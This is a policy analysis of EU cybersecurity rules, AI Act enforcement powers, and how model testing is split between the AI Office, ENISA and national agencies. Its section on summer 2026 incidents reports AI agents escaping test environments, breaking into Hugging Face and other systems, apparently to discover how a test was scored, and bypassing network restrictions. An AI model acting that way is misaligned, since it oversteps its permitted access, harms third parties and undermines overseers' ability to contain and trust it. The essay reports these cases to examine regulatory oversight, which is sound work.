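The Commission calls the EU's cybersecurity laws a "solid framework" that can withstand new threats "if implemented effectively", which is a large condition. The ESRB is less confident and warns of a lasting increase in risk to the financial system, for which no fully effective framework currently exists. The two statements are compatible because the ESRB is concerned with simultaneous attacks on many firms, while the Commission is mainly concerned with each firm's duties.

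Finance provides the best evidence in the Commission's favour. Financial market infrastructure, such as stock exchanges and clearing houses, rose a full maturity band in the 2026 edition of NIS360, ENISA's annual comparison of critical sectors. Security Affairs' *ENISA NIS360 2026* attributes much of the rise to DORA, which gave firms a clear structure and supervisors the means to enforce it. Finance also has more money than most sectors, so the same rules might not do as much elsewhere.

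Outside finance, electricity and telecommunications are also doing well, but health, public administration and water face greater challenges, according to CADE's *ENISA report highlights uneven cybersecurity maturity across critical sectors under NIS2*. These sectors depend on NIS2, a directive that binds organisations only through national law, whereas DORA is a regulation and applies directly. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass those national laws. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 for failing to report that they had fully done so. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, more than a year late. In July 2026 the Commission was still urging member states to transpose and implement the rules "as a matter of urgency".

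A water company in a country that does not yet have the new law may be covered only by older, narrower rules, or by none. Its national authority may lack the power to inspect or fine it. The company can still patch its systems during the delay, but patching is left to companies that would do it without the new law.

The Cyber Resilience Act has a different gap, which concerns older products. Its main duties start in December 2027 and will apply to products that come onto the market from then on, but to older products only if the manufacturer substantially changes them. Factories often keep equipment for ten years or more, so an industrial controller bought in 2020 could stay in use into the 2030s without the Act requiring the manufacturer to repair its flaws. The factory's operator still bears the risk and can only isolate or replace the controller.

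The shortage of people is harder to solve by law. Suppose a hospital group's IT team can test and install 50 fixes a month, and 40 arrive. If AI-assisted discovery doubles the number arriving to 80, the backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 180 after half a year. A new fix that had to wait its turn would then take more than three and a half months, even if a supervisor demanded faster work. The team can install the most important fixes first, but this leaves other flaws open, and models are good at combining flaws that look harmless on their own.

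Even if an AI tool of the kind the Grand Challenge is meant to produce let the same team install 100 fixes a month, clearing the backlog would take nine months. The hospital could also move some systems to a cloud provider that patches them itself, an option ENISA expects many smaller organisations to consider. This would save them work but increase their dependence on a few large suppliers, which worries the ESRB.

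The authorities have a similar problem. ENISA warns that NIS2 requires many more organisations to report incidents just as AI may increase the number of incidents, and that a simultaneous surge could exceed what national teams can handle. It also has doubts about its own capacity. The €200 million that the Commission lists for AI and cybersecurity pays for developing technology, and three large research projects on detecting and repairing attacks are to start at the end of 2026. A hospital that needs more administrators to install fixes will have to pay for them from its own budget.

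## From August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers and their first use

Laws such as NIS2 put duties on the organisations that attackers target. The AI Act puts duties on the companies that build the most capable models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It made its first demands later that month, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. By early December it had asked many questions but had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine.

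### How a case would proceed

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. A case might start with the Scientific Panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but it must inform the AI Board before it does.

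A case can also start with a complaint. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that businesses that build a model into their own products have a right to complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The victim of an attack has this right only if it also builds on the model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for reporting accidents during training, which outsiders seldom see.

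Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that a provider has to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer (Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*). The AI Office can first talk to the provider in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. A request is quick to send, but it gives the Commission only the provider's own account.

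Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself after consulting the AI Board. To check compliance, the office can do this only when the information it has gathered is insufficient. The Act sets no such condition for investigating a systemic risk, so the office could begin testing a model with dangerous cyber capabilities without first requesting information from its provider.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can ask for access through the provider's ordinary programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. This power probably covers access to a version of the model with the safety filters off, the kind AISI tests.

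Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A restriction might limit the model to vetted users, and a withdrawal would end its supply in the EU.

According to Springflod's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. OpenAI might promise to run all its cyber tests on computers with no route to the internet. Such a commitment could take effect much sooner than an order the company fights in court.

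Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that sellers of other products have under the EU's market surveillance regulation. The Commission must explain the grounds for a measure, tell the provider how to challenge it and normally give it at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

### Working out the fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or disobeying an order. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

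| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum can be much harsher than the percentage. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15% of that turnover.

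These are maximum fines. When setting the amount, the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that limit applies to banned uses of AI, not to the duties discussed here.

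### Older models have until 2027

Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market when the duties began on 2 August 2025. Without this delay, providers would have had to document training and testing finished before the duties existed.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that the Commission has to look at a model's release date as well as its developer. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o has a later deadline because it came out in 2024, before the duties began, while GPT-5 came out a few days after they began and does not.

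The extra year given to older models matters little for the cyber risks of 2026, because the models that alarmed European authorities were all newer. A person can still download an old open-weight model and train it further for hacking, but newer open-weight models, which don't get the extra year, are a better starting point.

### The incidents of the summer

The best-known incident happened on 9 July, just before the powers began. An OpenAI agent, a model that can act through software tools, escaped the closed environment where the company was testing its hacking skills. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that it reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents were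 involved.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Next Web described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR, which investigated it for a report in August, thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx reports that a configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and some of the tests dated back to April.

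In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. It also reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had bypassed network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then paused training of its most capable models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also mentions an OpenAI incident involving access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

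In a speech to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, Virkkunen also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. AISI had also had an incident in July. These were failures to contain models during testing and training, whereas most of Europe's preparations addressed the danger of a criminal using a model to attack someone.

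### OpenAI calls its own model critical

On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and giving the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

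OpenAI's "Critical" classification has no direct effect under the AI Act, because the term is the company's own. But OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so it has to explain in its Model Report why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission could also use the classification as a reason to investigate the model under Article 92. Irregular, the outside evaluator, found that Astra did not break into fully hardened targets, so OpenAI may have chosen the label partly as a precaution.

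Virkkunen was suspicious of developers' warnings in general. In an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she said that they might be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Applied as a rule, this would reward a company for describing its system in milder terms. It also leaves out safeguards, which can make a restricted version of a dangerous model reasonably safe to sell, so the Commission would do better to ask whether the safeguards work.

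### Which incidents the companies had to report

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents, which it defines by the harm they cause, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that causes little damage may not qualify. The Code is stricter because it also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, which providers must report within five days, and covers a model's whole life, including development.

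By the Code's standard, OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic probably had to report its three break-ins too, though this depends on how serious they were. An agent that probed a government website without getting in would be a weaker case for reporting. This all assumes that the Act covers models being tested, which some lawyers dispute.

On 31 July an official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", The Indian Express reported. OpenAI had concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and publicly disclosed the incident that week. If an informal briefing counts as an initial report, OpenAI's was roughly on time.

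In November, Virkkunen confirmed to Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO. She did not say which cases or companies, so it is unclear whether anyone had broken the reporting rules.

Some of the gaps may exist because companies did not know about the incidents. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Anthropic found its break-ins, some of them months old, only after it reviewed its records. Because the Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that monitors its tests badly can report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. The AI Office would have to prove that the monitoring was inadequate.

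### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Borak (2026) reported on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so Mondaq's date of 29 August must be too late. She counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

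According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. One, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The other, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Borak's article and dpa's describe the 30 or so companies as receiving both kinds, so it is unclear how many received the safety questions.

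The Commission did not name any companies at first. Virkkunen said some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 9 October she told dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. Including Chinese companies was sensible, since some of them publish powerful open-weight models.

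The safety questions covered security, the use of outside evaluators, and the monitoring of models after release. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

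The requests appear to be binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine it under Article 101 if it does not. In EU competition law, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without risking a fine, and Mondaq describes a similar rule for some AI systems under the AI Act.

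The Commission had to set a deadline for the replies but does not seem to have published it. Virkkunen said in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the companies had answered by 9 November. That is eleven weeks after the date Mätzler gives.

### Did the incidents prompt the requests?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and the three break-ins by Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's summary of the report adds that the two companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. This fits an official's statement in July that the Commission might follow up "more formally".

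The Commission would probably have sent a general round of questions in its first month of enforcement even without the incidents. Most recipients had no known incident, and the questions also covered copyright, which is unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents more likely influenced what the Commission asked the leading developers, especially about keeping models inside their test environments.

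A second round, on 6 November, was certainly a response to the incidents. The AI Office questioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, what kind they were, which models were responsible, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, says the Commission also wanted to know about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

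The Commission was asking these basic questions in November about an attack in July. It already had the companies' briefings, voluntary documents, incident reports and answers to the August requests. Either this material contained little about the incidents, or the AI Office had not asked the right questions sooner. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission still lacked an overall picture.

### Does the Act apply to a test that goes wrong?

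The companies may argue that the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before release puts these incidents beyond the Commission's power. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to such work. He said the Act's drafters had never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

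A Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for a law about escapes, but it does not show that the AI Act covers them. An attack with victims in Europe does not place the model on the EU market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term means planned trials outside a laboratory, and these escapes were accidents.

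The effect on Europe is also uncertain. Euronews reported that the Hugging Face attack affected customers in the EU, but Hardwareluxx reported that other models and data belonging to customers were untouched. The two accounts may refer to different kinds of effect, but the Commission would have to establish whether they do before relying on the official's argument.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market. People familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

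This argument is strongest for a model that was already on the market when the test took place. Claude Opus 4.7 went on general release in April. If its break-in happened after that, Anthropic would find it hard to call the test pre-release research. The argument is weaker for a model that had been used only inside the company, although *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models without a public release may fall under the Act. The Commission therefore needs to know which model did what, and when, and it asked about the models in its November questions.

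If Scannell is right, the gap in the law is serious, because a model can cause damage during testing months before anyone sells it, and testers often switch off the safeguards that customers get. Ordinary laws on hacking and compensation may still apply, but they mostly help only after the damage is done.

### No order or fine by December

In early December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Some headlines in October had already announced an EU investigation, but at that point the Commission was still only requesting information.

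Formal proceedings would probably force the Commission to say publicly which duties it thinks apply during testing, and the two companies could then challenge its interpretation in court. Other developers would benefit from knowing the Commission's position, since several have had similar incidents. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

The Commission also has political reasons to be careful. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects proceedings to increase the tension. The Commission can point out that its August requests also went to European and Chinese companies, but proceedings against two American companies would be easier to present as unfair, even though both disclosed the incidents themselves.

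In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called on the Commission to go further and use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. An evaluation, unlike a fine alone, would help with this because the AI Office could check a company's claims against the model.

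### Can the Commission stop a dangerous release?

These powers arguably come too late, since a provider needs no approval to release a model and may send its Model Report on the day of release. Developers also kept releasing models while the Commission was gathering information.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests, according to Mätzler |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
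| 6 November | The AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Early December | The Commission is still assessing the replies |

OpenAI released two models with strong cyber capabilities between the first requests and the end of the Commission's review. If either had proved dangerous to release, the Commission could have ordered its withdrawal only after people had begun using it.

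Defenders of the Act reply that most of its effect comes before a model is released. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* notes that a provider has to evaluate a model before placing it on the EU market. The provider must also justify the release in the Model Report. Having to defend this decision to a regulator gives a company a reason to test more carefully and to delay a model whose release it cannot justify.

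A possible restriction should add to this pressure, because it could cost a company more than a fine. Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion and earns 15% of it in the EU. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion, while losing all its EU sales would cost €7.5 billion a year. An order against one model would cost less, but the newest model is usually the one customers want.

This reply is plausible but hard to check. Model Reports are confidential, so nobody outside OpenAI and the AI Office can tell whether the duty to write one changed anything about either Astra release. The pressure also depends on companies believing that the Commission would issue an order, and it has started cautiously, with four months of letters. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the AI Office's choices in its first months would influence whether providers treated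 the Code as a serious compliance system or a voluntary gesture.

The Commission's power to evaluate a model before release is less certain. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has this power. Article 92 does not limit evaluations to models on the market, and the duty to notify the Commission of new models early could give it time for an evaluation. But the exemption for research and testing suggests otherwise, and the official who promised not to enforce during testing seems to have already given up much of this power. A provider could still agree to an early evaluation, as developers do with AISI.

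Even after a release, the Commission could act much faster than it did in 2026. If the AI Office had test results within six days of an announcement, as AISI did for Mythos Preview, and they showed a serious danger, it could use the urgent procedure to restrict the model before hearing the provider. This could still prevent most of the harm from a closed model, because the provider can switch off access at once, but even six days would be too long for an open-weight model.

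## Who should do the work: the AI Office, ENISA or national agencies

Britain had test results for Mythos Preview within six days because one institute had the model, the testers and close contact with ministers. In the EU, the powers and expertise needed for such a response are spread across several bodies. The AI Office has legal power over providers, ENISA knows software security, and national agencies such as Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI know their own countries' weak points.

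Throughout 2026, European politicians and experts disagreed about how to divide the work. In the spring, members of the European Parliament demanded that ENISA get access to Mythos, although the AI Office was the body in regular contact with Anthropic. The Commission's July Action Plan left the supervision of models with the AI Office and assigned ENISA and the Joint Research Centre to test them for defensive use. National governments questioned some of the Commission's plans to give ENISA more tasks. By December nobody had created a single European testing institute, and Parliament and governments were still working on the law that will determine ENISA's future role.

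### Staff, money and contracts

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in April 2026, and an article by Pisonero Hernández puts the number at 140. Its headcount looks similar to AISI's, but the AI Office also supports AI research, promotes the use of AI in industry and helps apply other parts of the AI Act. Far fewer of its staff can therefore work on testing the most advanced models.

| Body | Staff | Work with frontier models in 2026 |
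|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 125 to 140 in total | Supervises providers; pays contractors for technical help |
| ENISA | About 125 posts planned under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act | Tests American, Chinese and French models |
| BSI | More than 1,500 | Held talks with Anthropic in April, without test access |
| ANSSI | More than 600 | Takes part in France's AI evaluation institute |
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff | Tests models before and after release |

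The AI Office has struggled to hire. The Decoder, citing Transformer News, reported that key leadership posts were empty in the autumn of 2025. Andras Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, said rigid pay scales made it hard to attract people from private companies. Recruitment also took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime.

The AI Office hires its specialists on one-year contracts, and Farrell wants the Commission to offer permanent posts instead. By using short contracts, the Office gives up job security, one of the few advantages a public employer has over an AI company. Under the six-year limit, a tester who joined in 2024 would have to leave by 2030, taking several years' knowledge of the models and the people who build them.

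The AI Office has filled the important post of Lead Scientific Adviser, for which the Commission began recruiting in late 2024 and still had nobody in April 2026. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, had urged the Commission to look beyond its own staff, because the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader. The post went to an outsider, Alessandro Abate, as the EU began enforcing key provisions of the AI Act, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Abate studies how to verify and control systems whose behaviour is partly random. His expertise is useful for judging whether a provider's safeguards will hold, but breaking into a network takes a different skill, so the office still needs experienced cyber testers.

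It has tried to buy some of this skill from contractors. Farrell mentions a €9 million tender for outside evaluations of models, which probably led to the contract with the consortium that includes Capgemini. The sum is less than a tenth of AISI's public funding. Contractors can start sooner than new officials, but they may take much of what they learn with them when the contract ends.

ENISA is small for an agency that serves 27 countries. When the Commission proposed the current Cybersecurity Act in 2017, it planned to raise the agency's staff from 84 to 125 and its yearly budget from €11 million to €23 million. By 2025 the budget was roughly €27 million, which has to cover the vulnerability database, crisis exercises and advice to governments. Any specialist who tests models is therefore taken away from other work. Germany's BSI has more than ten times as many employees, though most of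 them do not work on AI either.

### Knowledge in one place, power in another

ENISA often finds security problems that it has no power to fix. In a survey for its 2026 report on cybersecurity in the EU, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to install critical fixes on critical systems, and 43% had gone a full year without assessing their security, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). These companies run computers for other organisations, so their customers are exposed too. ENISA can publish the figures and recommend improvements, but only a national authority can inspect such a company under NIS2 and order it to patch faster.

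ENISA has little power over the companies that build models. The AI Office has the opposite problem, because it can demand access to a model but has little experience of testing whether one can carry out cyber attacks.

ENISA's expertise in frontier AI is also recent. The agency left AI out of its November rating of the cyber threat to the EU because it is still assessing AI's effect, according to Help Net Security.

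National agencies have the closest contact with victims, and may learn from their countries' intelligence services which flaws foreign hackers are using. They also have strong legal grounds for keeping some of this information to themselves. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and NIS2 lets governments withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. ENISA can ask for such information but cannot compel agencies to share it.

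The larger countries have acted on their own without waiting for the EU. Germany's BSI held its own talks with Anthropic. France launched INESIA, an institute for evaluating AI, in early 2025. It connects existing bodies, including ANSSI and the national testing laboratory LNE, without creating a new agency. Spain has AESIA, which monitors whether organisations use AI safely.

These national efforts can also serve the EU. LNE belongs to the consortium that works for the AI Office, and the European Commission wants to build its planned evaluation capacity on the expertise emerging in member states. A small country without such a laboratory has less to contribute and will rely more on what the EU provides.

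### What the new Cybersecurity Act would change

The European Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act on 20 January 2026, eleven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, 2026) cites AI and quantum computing as changing the tools that attackers and defenders use. The proposal also covers the certification of secure products and the risks of foreign suppliers, which have caused more argument than ENISA's role.

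ENISA would become more active in day-to-day defence, issuing early alerts about threats and running a helpdesk for ransomware victims. Katalin Horváth, a technology lawyer in Budapest, notes that a linked change to NIS2 would confirm ENISA as part of the network through which national response teams cooperate. The same change would standardise the ransomware data that organisations report, including ransom payments if the authorities ask about them.

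Each member state would also have to lend ENISA two experts. These 54 people would add more than 40% to the 125 posts planned under the current act. ENISA would quickly gain staff with practical experience, who would bring contacts in every national agency. But a country with a 20-person response team would give up a tenth of it.

Governments raised this problem in the spring, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report of 22 May. They generally welcomed a stronger ENISA but asked for more clarity about the alerts, the helpdesk, its role in the network of response teams and the fees it would charge. In December 2024 they had already asked the Commission for a focused mandate for ENISA and a more precise division of tasks between it and other bodies.

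Several governments also asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal has the right legal basis. The Commission relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows common rules for the internal market. That is a more obvious basis for certifying a router sold in 27 countries than for deciding which foreign suppliers threaten a country's security.

Telecommunications ministers debated the proposal on 9 June. Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reports broad support for strengthening ENISA's mandate, but says the rules on suppliers remained the most sensitive point. Kitson's (2026) *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* reports that by 3 December governments had abandoned a provision that would have let the EU designate whole countries as cyber risks. Governments seem much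 more willing to accept help from an EU agency than to let the EU decide who threatens them.

Parliament is further behind. Its lead negotiator, Markéta Gregorová, who pressed for access to Mythos in the spring, favours a larger operational role for ENISA and greater involvement of member states, according to Tar (2026), in *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*. Under a provisional timetable from April, the industry committee would vote in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March, according to Tar and Newman (2026), in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*. Parliament and governments must then agree on a common text, so ENISA is unlikely to have its new mandate before the second half of 2027.

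Even then, ENISA would probably have no power over AI developers. The Council's progress report does not mention such a power, or AI models at all. ENISA might instead get more duties that have little to do with AI models. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, also wants ENISA to help protect elections, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*. Each new duty makes it harder for ENISA to keep its best specialists on testing models.

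### Who receives the incident reports

Governments have also guarded their information carefully in responding to a separate proposal. The Commission wanted companies to report cyber and data incidents through a single EU entry point run by ENISA. In October the Council agreed to replace this with one entry point in each member state and an information point at EU level (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Gregorová supports the single entry point, so Parliament may resist the change once it has agreed its own position.

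The difference could matter in a fast attack. Suppose criminals use a model to exploit the same flaw at one hospital in each of nine countries. Each national agency might treat its single incident as local, while an analyst with all nine reports could recognise a campaign within hours. Under the Council's version, that analyst depends on how quickly the national agencies pass on their reports.

This already seems to be a weakness. ENISA's 2026 report found that the EU still lacks a common, complete and timely picture of a crisis, according to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026). But a single entry point could fail or come under attack when everyone needs it. A hospital in trouble also usually needs help from someone nearby who speaks its language.

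### Proposals from the spring

The announcement of Mythos Preview prompted several proposals for change, of which Farrell's is the most detailed. He wants to give the AI Office more money, better pay and faster hiring so that it could test models as Britain's AISI does while also enforcing EU rules. He also wants the office's experts to be able to reach Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen directly when a model's abilities suddenly jump.

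Farrell goes further and suggests that the EU authorise the most capable models before their release, as it does with medicines and aircraft. This would close a gap in the AI Act, but it would need many more testers. If ten providers each released three such models a year and a cyber evaluation took four weeks, a single team could complete about 12 of the 30 evaluations. The office would need three teams for cyber risks alone, and more for the other dangers in the Code of Practice. With fewer teams, it would delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones without proper tests.

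Yoshua Bengio called for ways for governments or third parties to review the technology. Some now exist under the Code and the AI Act, although the provider normally chooses the outside evaluator. Bengio's proposal does not specify a reviewer, so either ENISA or a national institute could do the work.

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who advised the Commission on the Code, said it was time to agree on disclosure rules and oversight mechanisms. The Code partly provides for both, but the detailed disclosures go to the AI Office in confidence. A BSI specialist who has to warn German power companies about a new model may therefore know less about it than a Brussels official with no experience of protecting power grids. Sharing the cyber chapters of Model Reports with selected national experts would help, if providers' trade secrets can be kept safe.

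Daniel Privitera, the founder of the Berlin non-profit KIRA, said in April that Europe had no plan for securing access to frontier capabilities. The Commission's Blueprint and ENISA's access to several models are the beginnings of a plan, but both depend on the providers' consent.

### One central body or many

The best argument for a central body is the shortage of testers. Member states may have to lend ENISA 54 experts, who would be a substantial team if they worked together on frontier models. Split into pairs across 27 capitals, they could hardly build a cyber range, given that AISI needed five months to build its hardest one. With a central body, a provider would also have to negotiate only one set of security conditions.

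Centralisation can also protect secrets. If 27 agencies each hold the same list of unrepaired flaws, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 24%, compared with 1% for a single agency that is equally careful. But the single agency would be a more attractive target, especially if it also held providers' confidential test results, so the advantage depends on how well it protects itself.

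But national agencies may withhold information the central body needs. A government might have learned of a flaw from a spy or an ally who would be in danger if the information spread. Its intelligence service might also want to exploit the flaw, which is harder to justify because everyone else stays exposed. The Cyber Resilience Act contains a compromise for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only general information about a manufacturer's report, and the national response team can delay sending the details to other countries.

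A central body could avoid much of this problem by starting with flaws that its own tests uncover. ENISA puts no intelligence source at risk when it runs a model on open-source software. The agency could then build trust by sharing its findings before asking governments for theirs.

Spreading the work has other advantages. National agencies know which old systems their hospitals and railways use, and two independent teams can catch each other's mistakes. If a provider cuts off one European body, another may still have access. OpenAI's partnerships with several European governments already reduce this risk somewhat for its models.

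The weakness of this approach is that member states are unevenly prepared. InfoCom reports that national response teams averaged 54.76 out of 100 for maturity in ENISA's index, with large differences between countries. Only 17 member states had a national policy on coordinated disclosure, up from seven in 2024. A researcher in one of the other ten who uses an AI tool to find a serious flaw may not know whom to tell, or whether looking for it was legal. Leaving everything to national agencies would help Germany and France far more than those ten.

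It makes sense, then, to test models centrally and respond to attacks nationally. Choosing the central body to do the testing is harder. The AI Office can compel providers to cooperate, but they may be more open with ENISA, which cannot fine them and knows more about software security. If ENISA regularly tested models on the AI Office's behalf, though, providers might start treating it as part of the regulator and share less with it.

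Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have said publicly which European body it prefers. Their choices about access have still influenced the division of work, because a body needs access to a model to test it. ENISA became the EU's main tester of restricted American models partly because providers agreed to deal with it.

Evidence of a serious danger has to reach both the AI Office, which can restrict a model, and the 27 national agencies, which can warn hospitals and power companies, no matter who does the testing. The Action Plan is vague about how this would happen. It encourages the NIS Cooperation Group, in which national authorities coordinate their work under NIS2, to cooperate with the AI Board "as appropriate", and asks ENISA to explore ways of sharing information about threats with AI companies. It sets no deadline for passing on evidence of a serious danger.
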